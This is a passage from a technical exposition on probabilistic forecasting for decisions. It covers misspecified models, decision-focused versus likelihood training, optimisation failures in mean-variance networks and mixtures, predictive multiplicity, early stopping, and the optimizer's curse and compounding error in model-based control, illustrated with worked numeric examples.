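Neither method changes the direction of ŵ, so any grouping regret remains. Reducing it takes more data or some prior knowledge about the weights.

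### A model family that leaves out the truth

With a misspecified family, a model can lead to bad decisions even if its developers have unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Suppose an outcome is 0 with a probability of 90% and 10 with a probability of 10%, but the model can only produce Gaussian forecasts. The outcome has mean 1 and variance 9, so the expected log loss of a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s is

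ln s + (9 + (m − 1)²)/(2s²) + ½ ln 2π.

The lowest value is 2.52, at m = 1 and s = 3. Under this Gaussian, outcomes above 8 have a probability of only 1%, but their true probability is 10%. If protection against such outcomes costs 1 and going without it leads to a loss of 20 when they occur, protection is worthwhile when their probability exceeds 5%. A user who relies on the Gaussian therefore goes without protection and loses 2 on average, instead of spending 1.

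The family contains forecasts that lead to the right decision. Widening the Gaussian to a standard deviation of 4.26 raises the probability of an outcome above 8 to just over 5% and halves the expected cost, but it raises the log loss by 0.1. Moving the mean to 1.8 and the standard deviation to 3.8 leads to the same decision and raises the log loss by only 0.07. Training on log loss selects neither forecast, because both fit the common outcome less well.

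Using another strictly proper scoring rule can lead to worse decisions. In this example, narrowing the Gaussian always improves its CRPS, provided the mean is adjusted to suit. The best forecast is therefore the limiting case, a certain forecast of 0. Its expected CRPS is 1.00, compared with 1.48 for the Gaussian that log loss selects and 0.90 for the true distribution. A user with the certain forecast would never protect, however large the loss. Strictly proper rules select the same forecast only if the model family contains the true distribution. Otherwise, each rule selects a different approximation.

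The user in this example could discover the error from records, because outcomes above 8 happen ten times as often as forecast. Relabelling the 1% as 10% would remove all the regret, because every case has the same true distribution. A model too simple to distinguish safe cases from risky ones also has grouping regret. To reduce it, the developers would have to enlarge the model family or choose a different compromise within the existing one.

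### Three ways to learn from the same data

Choosing the compromise by its cost is the idea behind training on the decision loss. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, work out when this is better than maximum likelihood. They compare three methods that use the same n past outcomes and a known cost function:

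- **Fit then optimise:** fit the model by maximum likelihood, then take the Bayes action under the fitted model.
- **Fit for the decision:** choose the parameters whose Bayes action would have had the lowest average cost on the past outcomes.
- **Optimise on the sample:** use no model, and take the action that would have had the lowest average cost on the past outcomes.

If the family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods falls to zero in proportion to 1/n. For large n, fitting then optimising has the lowest regret, fitting for the decision comes next, and optimising on the sample has the highest. This holds for more than the average. For any level of regret, on the scale of 1/n, fitting then optimising is the least likely to exceed it. (Two methods can tie. For example, the methods that use the cost perform equally well if each possible action corresponds to exactly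 one setting of the parameters.)

If the family is misspecified, the ranking of the three methods reverses. As the data grows, the regret of optimising on the sample still falls to zero, but the other two methods can be left with a permanent regret. Fitting for the decision never has a larger permanent regret than fitting then optimising. In the Gaussian example, fitting then optimising has a permanent regret of 1, and the other two methods have none.

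The newsvendor problem, a standard stocking problem, shows where both orders come from. A shop stocks five products before it knows demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 5. Demand for product j is Gaussian with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. The model assumes the means are proportional to j and estimates only the factor, whose true value is 3. Elmachtoub and colleagues use this problem in their experiments. The table gives large-sample approximations of the regret, first for a model with the correct standard deviations and then for one that assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The lowest possible expected cost is 7.5.

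| Method | Correct model: average regret with n past outcomes | Wrong model: regret with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Fit then optimise | 0.75/n | 7.6 |
| Fit for the decision | 1.7/n | 6.8 |
| Optimise on the sample | 8.3/n | 0 |

With the correct model, the true factor leads to the best orders, and near this optimum the cost curve is flat. A small error in the estimated factor f therefore causes a regret of about

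½ · H · (f − 3)²,

where H measures how sharply the expected cost bends. Average regret is then proportional to the variance of the estimate. A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that no well-behaved method has a lower variance than maximum likelihood in large samples.

Fitting for the decision has a higher variance because it discards information: the slope of its training loss depends only on whether demand exceeded the order, not on the size of the difference. In this problem, that makes the variance 2.2 times as high. Optimising on the sample also ignores the relationship between the products and estimates five separate orders, which multiplies the regret by a further factor of five.

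With the wrong model, maximum likelihood still finds the correct factor, but the inflated standard deviations lead the shop to order far too much of the first four products. Training on the cost instead lowers the factor to compensate. This also reduces the order for the fifth product, which was already right, so the best compromise removes only about a tenth of the regret. Training on the cost finds the best decisions the model family allows, but these may still be poor.

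Elmachtoub and colleagues found the predicted rankings of the methods in experiments with as few as 10 to 50 past outcomes. They then gradually changed the model's assumed standard deviations from correct to wrong. While the model was close to correct, fitting then optimising did best, and regret fell for every method as the sample grew. As the model became worse, the ranking gradually reversed, and larger samples stopped reducing regret for the two methods that used the model. The same pattern appeared in a portfolio problem, in which an investor divides money between assets with uncertain returns.

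Most forecasting models also have inputs, such as the evening's weather. Optimising on the sample then fails unless one restricts the possible rules, because a rule could memorise the best action for each past case and do anything in new ones. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the other two methods still compare in the same way. Fitting then optimising is better in large samples if the model is correct, but it is never better with unlimited data if the model is misspecified.

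### Nearly correct models

These theorems leave a gap where most practical models lie. No model is exactly correct, and taken literally, the results for large samples imply that the tiniest misspecification can reverse the order. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, close the gap by splitting the regret into terms of different sizes:

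| Term | Fit then optimise | Fit for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | permanent regret of the best-fitting parameters | permanent regret of the least costly parameters, which is never larger |
| Proportional to 1/√n | random, with mean zero | none |
| Proportional to 1/n | smaller if the model is nearly correct | larger if the model is nearly correct |

The term in 1/√n arises because the best-fitting parameters of a misspecified model usually do not minimise the expected cost. The cost curve is flat at its minimum but slopes at these parameters, so a small estimation error raises or lowers the cost in direct proportion. In large samples, the term's positive and negative values cancel, so it makes the regret less predictable without changing its average.

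The 2025 paper calls the advantage in the constant and the 1/√n term a "universal double benefit" of fitting for the decision. When the model is nearly correct, however, the constants are almost equal and the 1/n term can decide the comparison. In the newsvendor problem, maximum likelihood's lower variance reduces its average regret by about 0.92/n relative to fitting for the decision. If a slight misspecification gives maximum likelihood an extra permanent regret of 0.01, it still has the lower average regret until the shop has about 90 past outcomes. With an extra permanent regret of 0.001, it stays ahead until about 900. More data therefore strengthens the case for training on the cost if the model is misspecified.

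The paper also compares how likely each method's regret is to exceed a given level, for any sample size n. Let κ be the permanent regret of fitting for the decision, and δ the extra permanent regret of fitting then optimising. For levels between κ and κ + δ, fitting for the decision is much less likely to exceed the level once the sample is reasonably large. If the model is nearly correct, fitting then optimising is less likely to exceed levels above κ plus some multiple of δ, apart from an error that shrinks as n grows. The multiple is about 1.8 in the newsvendor problem. For levels between these two ranges, neither method is always better. Fitting by maximum likelihood then optimising can therefore make very large regrets less likely, even when its permanent regret is slightly higher.

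These bounds help explain the pattern, but they are too loose to predict it well. For a model with q parameters fitted to n past outcomes, part of the error is of order q^(9/4)/√n. With ten parameters and 10,000 outcomes, this is 1.8 before any constants, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Standard learning theory is even less informative here, because its bound, of order √(q/n), covers all parameter settings at once and so can't be used to tell the methods apart.

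Simulations in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) support the main conclusion. They vary the direction and degree of misspecification in the newsvendor problem. With mild misspecification, fitting then optimising had the lowest regret, fitting for the decision came second, and optimising on the sample came third. Fitting for the decision did best in an intermediate regime, where neither misspecification nor sampling error dominates.

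### When the cost belongs in the training loss

Scarce data alone is therefore not a reason to train on the cost. If the model family is correct, the best use of a small sample is to learn as much as possible about the outcomes, and maximum likelihood does this better than a loss that only measures their effect on the decision. The grower with 100 nights of records gains nothing by minimising the recorded cost instead of modelling temperatures. If the model has many parameters, its developers should also recalibrate it or penalise large weights.

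The argument for training on the cost depends on the model being misspecified. A model family that cannot match the whole distribution must be wrong somewhere, and the cost function determines where errors matter least. Developers can look for misspecification by training on samples of increasing size and measuring the cost on new cases. If the cost keeps falling, limited data is still an important source of error. If it levels off well above what a more flexible model achieves, the family is probably too small.

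A larger model family is not always better, because a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate reliably from the available data. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that a small, misspecified model may then lead to better decisions. The small model would have lower variance but some regret that more data would not remove, and training it on the cost of the resulting decisions could reduce that regret.

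These theorems apply poorly to large neural networks. They assume that a single setting of the parameters is best, but many settings of a network's parameters produce identical forecasts. They also assume that the gap between the training loss the optimiser reaches and the lowest possible training loss shrinks faster than 1/n, which is not guaranteed for a network trained in many small random steps.

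## How optimisation stops at poor solutions

A model with enough data and capacity can still produce poor forecasts after training. An optimiser uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. That slope may be too small to correct the worst forecasts, or it may lead to a solution that no small step improves. Developers must also choose when to stop training, and the usual criterion can lead them to stop too early or too late.

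### A network that fails to fit a sine wave

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on an easy task: predicting a mean m and a variance v for each x, where the outcome follows the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error as the loss, which needs only the mean, the network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With log loss, it still hadn't fitted part of the curve after 10 million updates, and predicted a nearly straight line with a large variance there. The failure persisted across optimisers and architectures, although larger networks did somewhat better.

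Apart from a constant, the log loss of a Gaussian forecast is

½ ln v + (y − m)²/(2v).

Its slopes with respect to the two predictions are

(m − y)/v for the mean, and (v − (y − m)²)/(2v²) for the variance.

The first slope averages zero only if m is the true mean, and the second only if v equals the average squared error. The true distribution is therefore still the best forecast, as strict properness requires. Optimisation can stop at poor solutions because the first slope is divided by v.

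Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line. Errors above and below the line cancel, so small changes to the parameters help little, and the predicted variance v settles at the average squared error, about 0.08. The network then begins to fit the curve at one end, where v falls towards the noise variance, 0.0001. From then on, an error of a given size counts about 800 times as much there as elsewhere.

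Under log loss, once the predicted variance v matches the squared error, the slope for the predicted mean m is about 1/(m − y), so the smallest errors produce the largest slopes, the reverse of what happens under squared error. A typical error of 0.01 in the well-fitted region produces a slope of 100, while a typical error of 0.28 in the poorly fitted region produces a slope of 3.5. As more of the curve fits well, the remaining points lose influence. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often training draws each example. By the end of training, points in the poorly fitted region had about a hundredth of the weight that uniform sampling would give them.

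Fitting one of the neglected points would lower its log loss by about 3.3 on average, but the optimiser follows the slope of the loss, which is weak for these points. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same effect for datasets in which some ranges of the outcome are rare. Those ranges are often the ones that matter most to a decision maker.

A stalled network of this kind could make a predictable frost look like random variation to the fruit grower. Suppose that the temperature on clear nights is close to either −1 °C or 7 °C, equally often, and that the evening's measurements show which it will be. A network that has not learned to tell these nights apart predicts a mean of 3 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, which gives a 23% chance of frost every time. With L = 10, the grower protects the trees every clear night at a cost of 1, although protecting them only on the cold nights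 would cost 0.5 on average. Recalibration would raise the 23% to about 49% but leave the decision unchanged, because all of the regret is grouping regret.

Seitzer and colleagues found similar neglect in a more practical task, predicting how an object moves along a line after an agent acts. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 with log loss and 0.0064 with a corrected version of it. The network trained on log loss fitted the easy cases very accurately and assigned high uncertainty to a long tail of difficult ones. The researchers found that these ignored cases were the most important to model correctly, because they involved non-trivial physical interactions.

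### Real noise and poor fits

The correction, called β-NLL, multiplies each case's log loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when computing slopes. This changes an error's weight from 1/v to 1/v^(1−β). At β = 0 this is ordinary log loss, and at β = 1 the slopes for the mean are the same as under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues generally got the best balance at β = 0.5. In the sine example, that value reduces the ratio of weights from 800 to about 28.

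Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) go further in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* by training the mean with the same gradient it would have under squared error and stopping the variance from influencing any layers the two predictions share. They prove that the mean is then as accurate as that of a network trained to predict only the mean.

Removing the weights altogether can make the estimated mean less reliable, because a large variance sometimes reflects real noise. Giving noisy points less weight then improves the estimate, for the same reason that maximum likelihood is efficient when the model is correct. Early in training, though, the network cannot distinguish noise from its own poor fit. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, therefore recommend a warm-up, in which the variance stays fixed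 while the network learns the mean. Nix and Weigend had already advised this when they introduced such networks in 1994, but later users often skipped it.

Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced the failure on the sine wave, and a warm-up cured it. So did a stronger penalty on the parameters that predict the variance than on those that predict the mean. They also offer a second explanation of the failure, based on local minima. Take 100 outcomes from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model may choose a variance for each group but only one mean for both. Up to a constant, the average log loss with the best variances is then

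¼ ln(0.25 + (m − 2)²) + ¼ ln(0.01 + (m − 5)²).

This function has one minimum near m = 2.1 and another near m = 5. The second is lower by about 0.8, but an optimiser that starts below 3.4 and moves downhill ends at the first, where the model assigns a lot of noise to the more predictable group. A warm-up would start from the overall mean of 3.5, which is only slightly above the point where the optimiser begins to reach the better minimum.

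### Mixtures that lose a mode

More data does not necessarily remove bad local optima. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves this for mixtures of three or more Gaussians, a common model for outcomes that cluster around several values, or modes. The result holds even in a favourable case, where every component has the same known weight and spread, the components are far apart, and the model family contains the true distribution. It disproves Srebro's conjecture that, with unlimited data, every local maximum of the likelihood in this case is also a global one.

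Their counterexample has two true centres near each other and a third far away. Suppose outcomes cluster around −5, 5 and 50, each with probability 1/3 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with one centre at 0 and two at 50 is stuck, because moving one centre away from 50 halves the model's density there and brings no gain until that centre gets close to the other outcomes. The log loss of this solution is about 8.1 above the minimum, and the gap grows without limit as the two nearby true centres move apart.

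The stuck model has lost two modes and gives the third too much weight. The true probability of an outcome below −3 is 33%, but the model gives 0.05%. If protection against such outcomes costs 1 and an unprotected loss is 10, a user who relies on the model goes without protection and loses 3.3 on average. Another user should prepare for outcomes near 50 only if their probability exceeds 50%. The model gives 67% when the true probability is 33%, so this user prepares when they should not. A plot of past outcomes would reveal the mistake in this simple case, but it is much harder to see when the forecast depends on many inputs. Diffusion models can also give a mode the wrong weight.

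Practitioners usually fit such a mixture with the EM algorithm, which estimates the probability that each component produced each outcome, moves each centre to the average of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. They often start with centres drawn at random from the data. In the example, there is a 2/9 probability that such a draw places two centres near 50 and one in the other group, in which case EM ends at the bad solution.

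With more components, random starts can fail almost every time. Jin and colleagues arrange the true centres in two distant groups, each split into two smaller groups, and so on. If a group starts with the wrong number of centres, EM usually cannot correct it. Their recursion implies that at most 50% of starts reach the best solution with 4 components, 8% with 8 components, and about 0.1% with 16 components. They also prove that gradient ascent almost never converges to a strict saddle point, where the likelihood still rises in some direction. Bad local maxima are therefore the likely cause of the failures.

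This is a worst case, with distances that shrink by a factor of 100 at each level, and ordinary data may be much easier to fit. But the arrangement shows that more data and repeated random starts are not guaranteed to be enough. Jin and colleagues recommend careful initialisation, for example with centres estimated by a different method.

### Why large networks have fewer bad minima

These examples involve small or restricted models. Large networks seem to avoid many such traps, partly because their parameters can move in many directions. A point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the loss falls in none of these directions, and with millions of parameters it often falls in at least one. Jin and colleagues attribute to Pascanu and colleagues the view that saddle points, rather than poor local optima, are the main difficulty in problems of this size.

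A second argument applies to networks with at least as many parameters as training examples. Let e be the list of errors on the n training examples, and let J be the table of slopes of the n predictions with respect to the parameters. The slope of the squared-error loss is proportional to Jᵀe. At any point where the rows of J are linearly independent, small parameter changes can move each prediction separately, and Jᵀe is zero only if every error is zero. Such a point with zero slope is therefore a global minimum of the training loss.

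In practice, repeated training runs reach very similar results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 image classifiers whose training differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points.

The argument about J has two limits. First, its condition may only barely hold. In the stalled sine network, the internal features were close to linear in x across the unfitted region, so small changes to the last layer could shift or tilt the predicted line there but hardly bend it. Second, the argument concerns only the training loss, whose global minimum may be useless. If a network predicts a mean and a variance, and its means match every training outcome exactly, its log loss falls without limit as the variances shrink to zero, so the best possible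 training score comes from forecasting with complete certainty.

### Equal scores, different decisions

Training runs that reach nearly the same loss on new data may still produce models that lead to different decisions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model fitted to data from the early weeks of an epidemic. These data determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period.

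A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with a period of 2.5 days. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 6%. A hospital that has to order beds needs to know which to expect, but the training loss doesn't distinguish them. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value for the infectious period determined which peak the trained model predicted. Neither model misspecification nor a bad local minimum caused the difference. Outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, would settle which peak to expect.

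Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test was between 83.4% and 84.4%. A common shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows if it shares most of its words with the first. On a test where this shortcut fails, accuracy varied much more, and its rank correlation with standard accuracy was only 0.07. Choosing the version with the best standard score would therefore have been almost no help on the second test.

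These tests use unusual inputs, but models can also disagree about ordinary cases. Suppose the true probability of frost is 1%, and two models forecast 0.1% and 1.9%. Both are wrong by 0.9 percentage points, so they have the same expected Brier score. A grower who would lose 200 if frost hit unprotected trees, and who protects them when the forecast is above 0.5%, would do so under the second forecast but not under the first. Leaving the trees unprotected doubles the expected cost from 1 to 2.

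Only the models' closeness to the true probabilities limits how much their forecasts can disagree. If each model's excess Brier score is at most ε, the average squared difference between their forecasts is at most 4ε. With ε = 0.0001, the forecasts can typically differ by 2 percentage points. That difference is harmless to someone with a threshold of 50%, unless a forecast is close to it, but large for a grower whose threshold is 0.5%.

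Models with nearly the same error can give different predictions for the same case. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of models with nearly the same error a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set by a tolerance around the error of a reference model and says the right tolerance depends on the application. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes these sets as common in noisy tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend. According to earlier work cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), predictions vary most near decision boundaries, and the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Variation near a boundary matters most to a decision maker because a small change in the forecast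 there can reverse the action.

A developer can estimate the disagreement with fairly little computation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models closely approximated the disagreement within a set of roughly 2 million. The models have to be diverse, so developers should vary the training data as well as the parameters. They can then choose the version with the lowest incurred cost on held-out cases, with little loss in the general score. The held-out data must contain enough costly events, or the choice will mostly reflect luck. Developers also can't find an error by comparing runs if every run shares it, as with the sine wave failure, which appeared consistently across ten random seeds.

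### When to stop training

A single training run also produces different versions of a model, and developers usually keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out validation data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that this version is often a compromise between calibration error and refinement error, which generally reach their minima at different times. The expected loss under a proper scoring rule is the sum of the two. The best possible relabelling of the forecasts would remove the calibration error but not the refinement error, which is low when the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones.

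In deep learning, a network typically becomes overconfident once it separates the training examples almost perfectly, though it may still be getting better at telling new cases apart. The validation loss starts to rise when calibration error grows faster than refinement error falls, and the developer stops training.

The table shows how this could affect a grower with L = 10. The true probability of frost is 2% on half the nights and 20% on the rest.

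| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast when the true probability is 2% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Forecast when the true probability is 20% | 11% | 60% |
| Expected log loss | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Expected log loss after recalibration | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Grower's average cost per night | 1 | 0.6 |

The earlier version is perfectly calibrated and scores better, but it leads the grower to protect every night. The later version leads to the right decision each time, even though it is badly overconfident. Recalibration would correct the later version's probabilities, but it wouldn't enable the earlier version to distinguish between nights.

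Berta and colleagues analyse the effect in logistic regression, varying the strength of a penalty on the weights instead of training time. Refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration error also depends on its length, so the two need not be lowest at the same penalty. As the penalty weakens, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first if most inputs are about equally informative, a pattern they also observe in computer vision, but refinement error does so first if a few informative inputs are hidden among many poor ones.

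The proposed remedy is to recalibrate every candidate version on the validation data, keep the one with the lowest loss after recalibration, and then recalibrate it for use. The recalibration method is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one constant. In the theoretical model, the remedy reduces log loss by up to 25% where the two minima are far apart, and by 2% in a more typical example. On three image datasets, it gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and recalibrating afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but results on small ones were noisy, partly because a small validation set makes the comparison unreliable.

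### Variance training in 2026

Stopping training too early may also explain some reported failures of networks that predict a mean and a variance. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained such networks on molecular, image and tabular data and generally did not see the optimisation failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. They kept training until the predicted mean stopped improving on held-out data. They suspect that others stopped when the validation log loss was lowest, before the network had learned the mean well.

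Plain log loss sometimes made the mean less accurate. On four molecular energy targets, a network trained with it had an average error 4% to 7% higher than a network with a constant variance. On most other targets, it did as well or better. These differences are much smaller than the threefold difference in the object-movement task.

A more serious problem was that the variances collapsed towards zero, which is expected under the log loss when a network can fit every training example. Suppose the predicted temperature is 2 °C and the true standard deviation is also 2 °C, so the chance of frost is 16%. If the network's standard deviation is 0.2 °C, the forecast chance of frost is practically zero, and a grower with L = 10 wrongly leaves the trees uncovered. Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often still ranked the cases correctly, so multiplying them by a constant fitted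 to held-out data restored much of their value. Training only the mean, then using held-out data to fit the variance from the network's intermediate layers, gave results that were at least as good on most targets. On one target, 200 held-out examples were enough for this method to outperform the jointly trained networks.

Longer training doesn't always fix the problem. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) uses R² to measure how regularly variance contracts in such networks, where a value near 1 means regular contraction. On one dataset, R² was 0.16 with ordinary log loss, 0.51 with much longer training, and 0.58 with the best of ten random starts. It was 0.95 with β-NLL, so the training loss seems to be the main cause of the irregularity, at least on that dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also treats joint training of the mean m and variance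 v as unstable, and has the network predict m/v and −1/(2v) instead.

Predicting a variance can improve the mean. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a predicted scale to three networks that forecast electricity prices in five markets. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%. Two of the networks used β-NLL. The third, which improved most, used the ordinary log loss of a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. Stirn and colleagues had found that predicting the variance made the mean worse in much smaller networks on other kinds of data. Cataldo leaves open what determines whether the mean improves or worsens.

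## Why a likely dynamics model can be a poor one for control

Robots and industrial controllers often use a probabilistic model to plan many actions in a row. Unlike a frost forecast, which does not change the weather, these plans affect which situations the model has to predict next. Small prediction errors can then lead to costly decisions in new ways. A search for the best plan favours plans whose costs the model underestimates, errors accumulate over many steps, and the chosen plan may lead to states that are rare in the training data.

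### How a controller plans with a learned model

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. For a walking robot, the state might consist of joint angles and speeds, and the action of motor torques. Developers record many transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and usually train the model to minimise log loss on them. (Many dynamics models predict a mean and a variance, so they can also suffer from the optimisation failures of such networks.)

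A typical controller then repeats four steps:

1. Sample a few hundred action sequences, each perhaps 20 steps long.
2. Roll out each sequence. The model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on, while the controller adds up the predicted costs.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest predicted costs, sample new ones close to them, and repeat this a few times.
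4. Carry out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, observe the new state and plan again.

The search in step 3 is called the cross-entropy method. *Back on Track* (2026) uses it for robot planning because it works with costs that do not vary smoothly with the actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a variant that draws several models consistent with the data and computes each plan's expected return over them. Instead of searching at each step, developers can use rollouts to train a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state.

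### The plan that looks best

Suppose 100 candidate plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors in predicting it are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's prediction for each plan is unbiased, but the controller picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The lowest of 100 such errors averages −2.5σ, so the chosen plan costs, on average, 2.5σ more than predicted.

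*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs whenever people choose by unbiased but noisy estimates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the truly best plan's predicted cost, and its true cost is no lower than the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost therefore exceeds its prediction by at least as much as the best plan's does. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best plan, so the chosen plan's true cost is, on average, at least as high as predicted.

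The curse is weaker when the plans clearly differ in quality. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85σ. If their true values are σ apart, it falls to 0.54σ and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original paper, which gave the disappointment as 0.22σ. Shared errors also help, because an error that affects all plans equally does not change their order. If the errors of each pair of the 100 plans have a correlation of 0.9, the disappointment falls from 2.5σ to 0.8σ.

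When all plans are equally good, the curse makes the chosen plan cost more than predicted but causes no regret. Regret arises when the controller chooses an uncertain plan over a reliable one. Suppose it also has a familiar plan whose cost it predicts exactly, and each of the 100 unfamiliar plans truly costs 2σ more. At least one unfamiliar plan will look better than the familiar one about 90% of the time, so the average regret is 1.8σ. With only ten unfamiliar plans, this happens 21% of the time and the average regret is 0.4σ, so searching more unfamiliar plans makes the decision worse on average.

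Experiments show this effect in some planners. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), which plans with a model of compressed images, the gap between predicted and actual progress grew from 8.6 to 16.7 as the search continued, while actual progress stalled. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found a milder pattern, in which every planner predicted a return about 2 higher than it received, mainly because of how the method estimates rewards beyond the end of the plan. Adding gradient-based optimisation to a sampling search did not make the planner exploit the model's errors more than sampling alone did.

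Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true costs vary around a mean m with variance τ², the adjusted estimate is

m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) · (estimate − m).

This adjustment turns an unbiased estimate into a calibrated one. An estimate is unbiased if, for plans with a true cost of 5, the predictions average 5. It is calibrated if, for plans with a predicted cost of 5, the true costs average 5. Choosing the lowest estimate causes no disappointment if the estimates are calibrated given everything the controller compares. In the example with 100 equally good plans, τ is zero, so every adjusted estimate equals m. Ben-Haim points out that the distributions the adjustment requires are difficult to know.

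### Errors that accumulate

Predictions can also be far off for a plan that no search has selected. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good actions over time, usually uses rewards, which are negative costs. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for a discount factor γ below 1. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards from state s, and is at most 1/(1 − γ).

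Let V̂(s) be the value that the model predicts for the same policy. Assume that the model has the right rewards and that, in every state, its probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε. With s′ for the real next state and ŝ for a draw from the model, the two values satisfy

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] and V̂(s) = r(s) + γE[V̂(ŝ)].

Subtracting the second from the first, and adding and subtracting γE[V(ŝ)], gives

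V(s) − V̂(s) = γ(E[V(s′)] − E[V(ŝ)]) + γE[V(ŝ) − V̂(ŝ)].

The first term is the effect of one wrong prediction. Because V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value error in any state. So Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and therefore

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, and the highest possible value is 100. A one-step error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore distort the value by almost a tenth of its range. The square appears because the model can be wrong at any of the roughly 100 steps that matter, and each error can throw off the value by about 100 steps' worth of reward.

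Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this argument counts some errors more than once. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and the real system still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 9.0 in the example. No smaller bound is possible. If a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance of breaking down for good at each step, the error is exactly 9.0. The two bounds differ more for larger errors. At ε = 0.02 the standard one allows an error of 198, which is impossible, and the improved one allows 66.

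Both bounds limit the gap between the predicted and actual values of a single policy. The policy that is best under the model can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. To guarantee ε ≤ 0.001 from the log loss through Pinsker's inequality, a developer would need an excess log loss below 0.000002 in every state, and could not confirm this from an average over validation data.

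Errors in real systems are often much smaller than in this worst case. For a plan of H steps, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error in the probabilities of the final states by Hε, which is only 2 percentage points for 20 steps at ε = 0.001. When a model predicts positions and speeds, the total error depends on whether the system magnifies small differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes errors that grow geometrically at a rate K. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies earlier errors by 1.1, the total after 20 steps is 0.57, compared with 0.09 if each step multiplies them by 0.9.

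Shorter rollouts accumulate less model error, but they make the controller depend more on an estimate of what happens after the rollout ends. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) cites work by Sims and colleagues in which truncated rollouts led to overestimated values, and eventually to collapse, even with an exact dynamics model.

Frequent observation of the real state also corrects errors. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compared six methods of estimating a wheeled robot's position as it followed a path. Ranking the methods by their errors over 20 steps without new measurements matched their ranking in actual control less well than ranking them by their errors with the recorded measurements included. These were state estimators rather than planning models, but a long rollout without corrections could be a similarly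 misleading test of a planning model when the controller observes the state at every step.

### States that the plan makes common

Training on the average log loss gives little weight to rare states, but a planner can make those states common.

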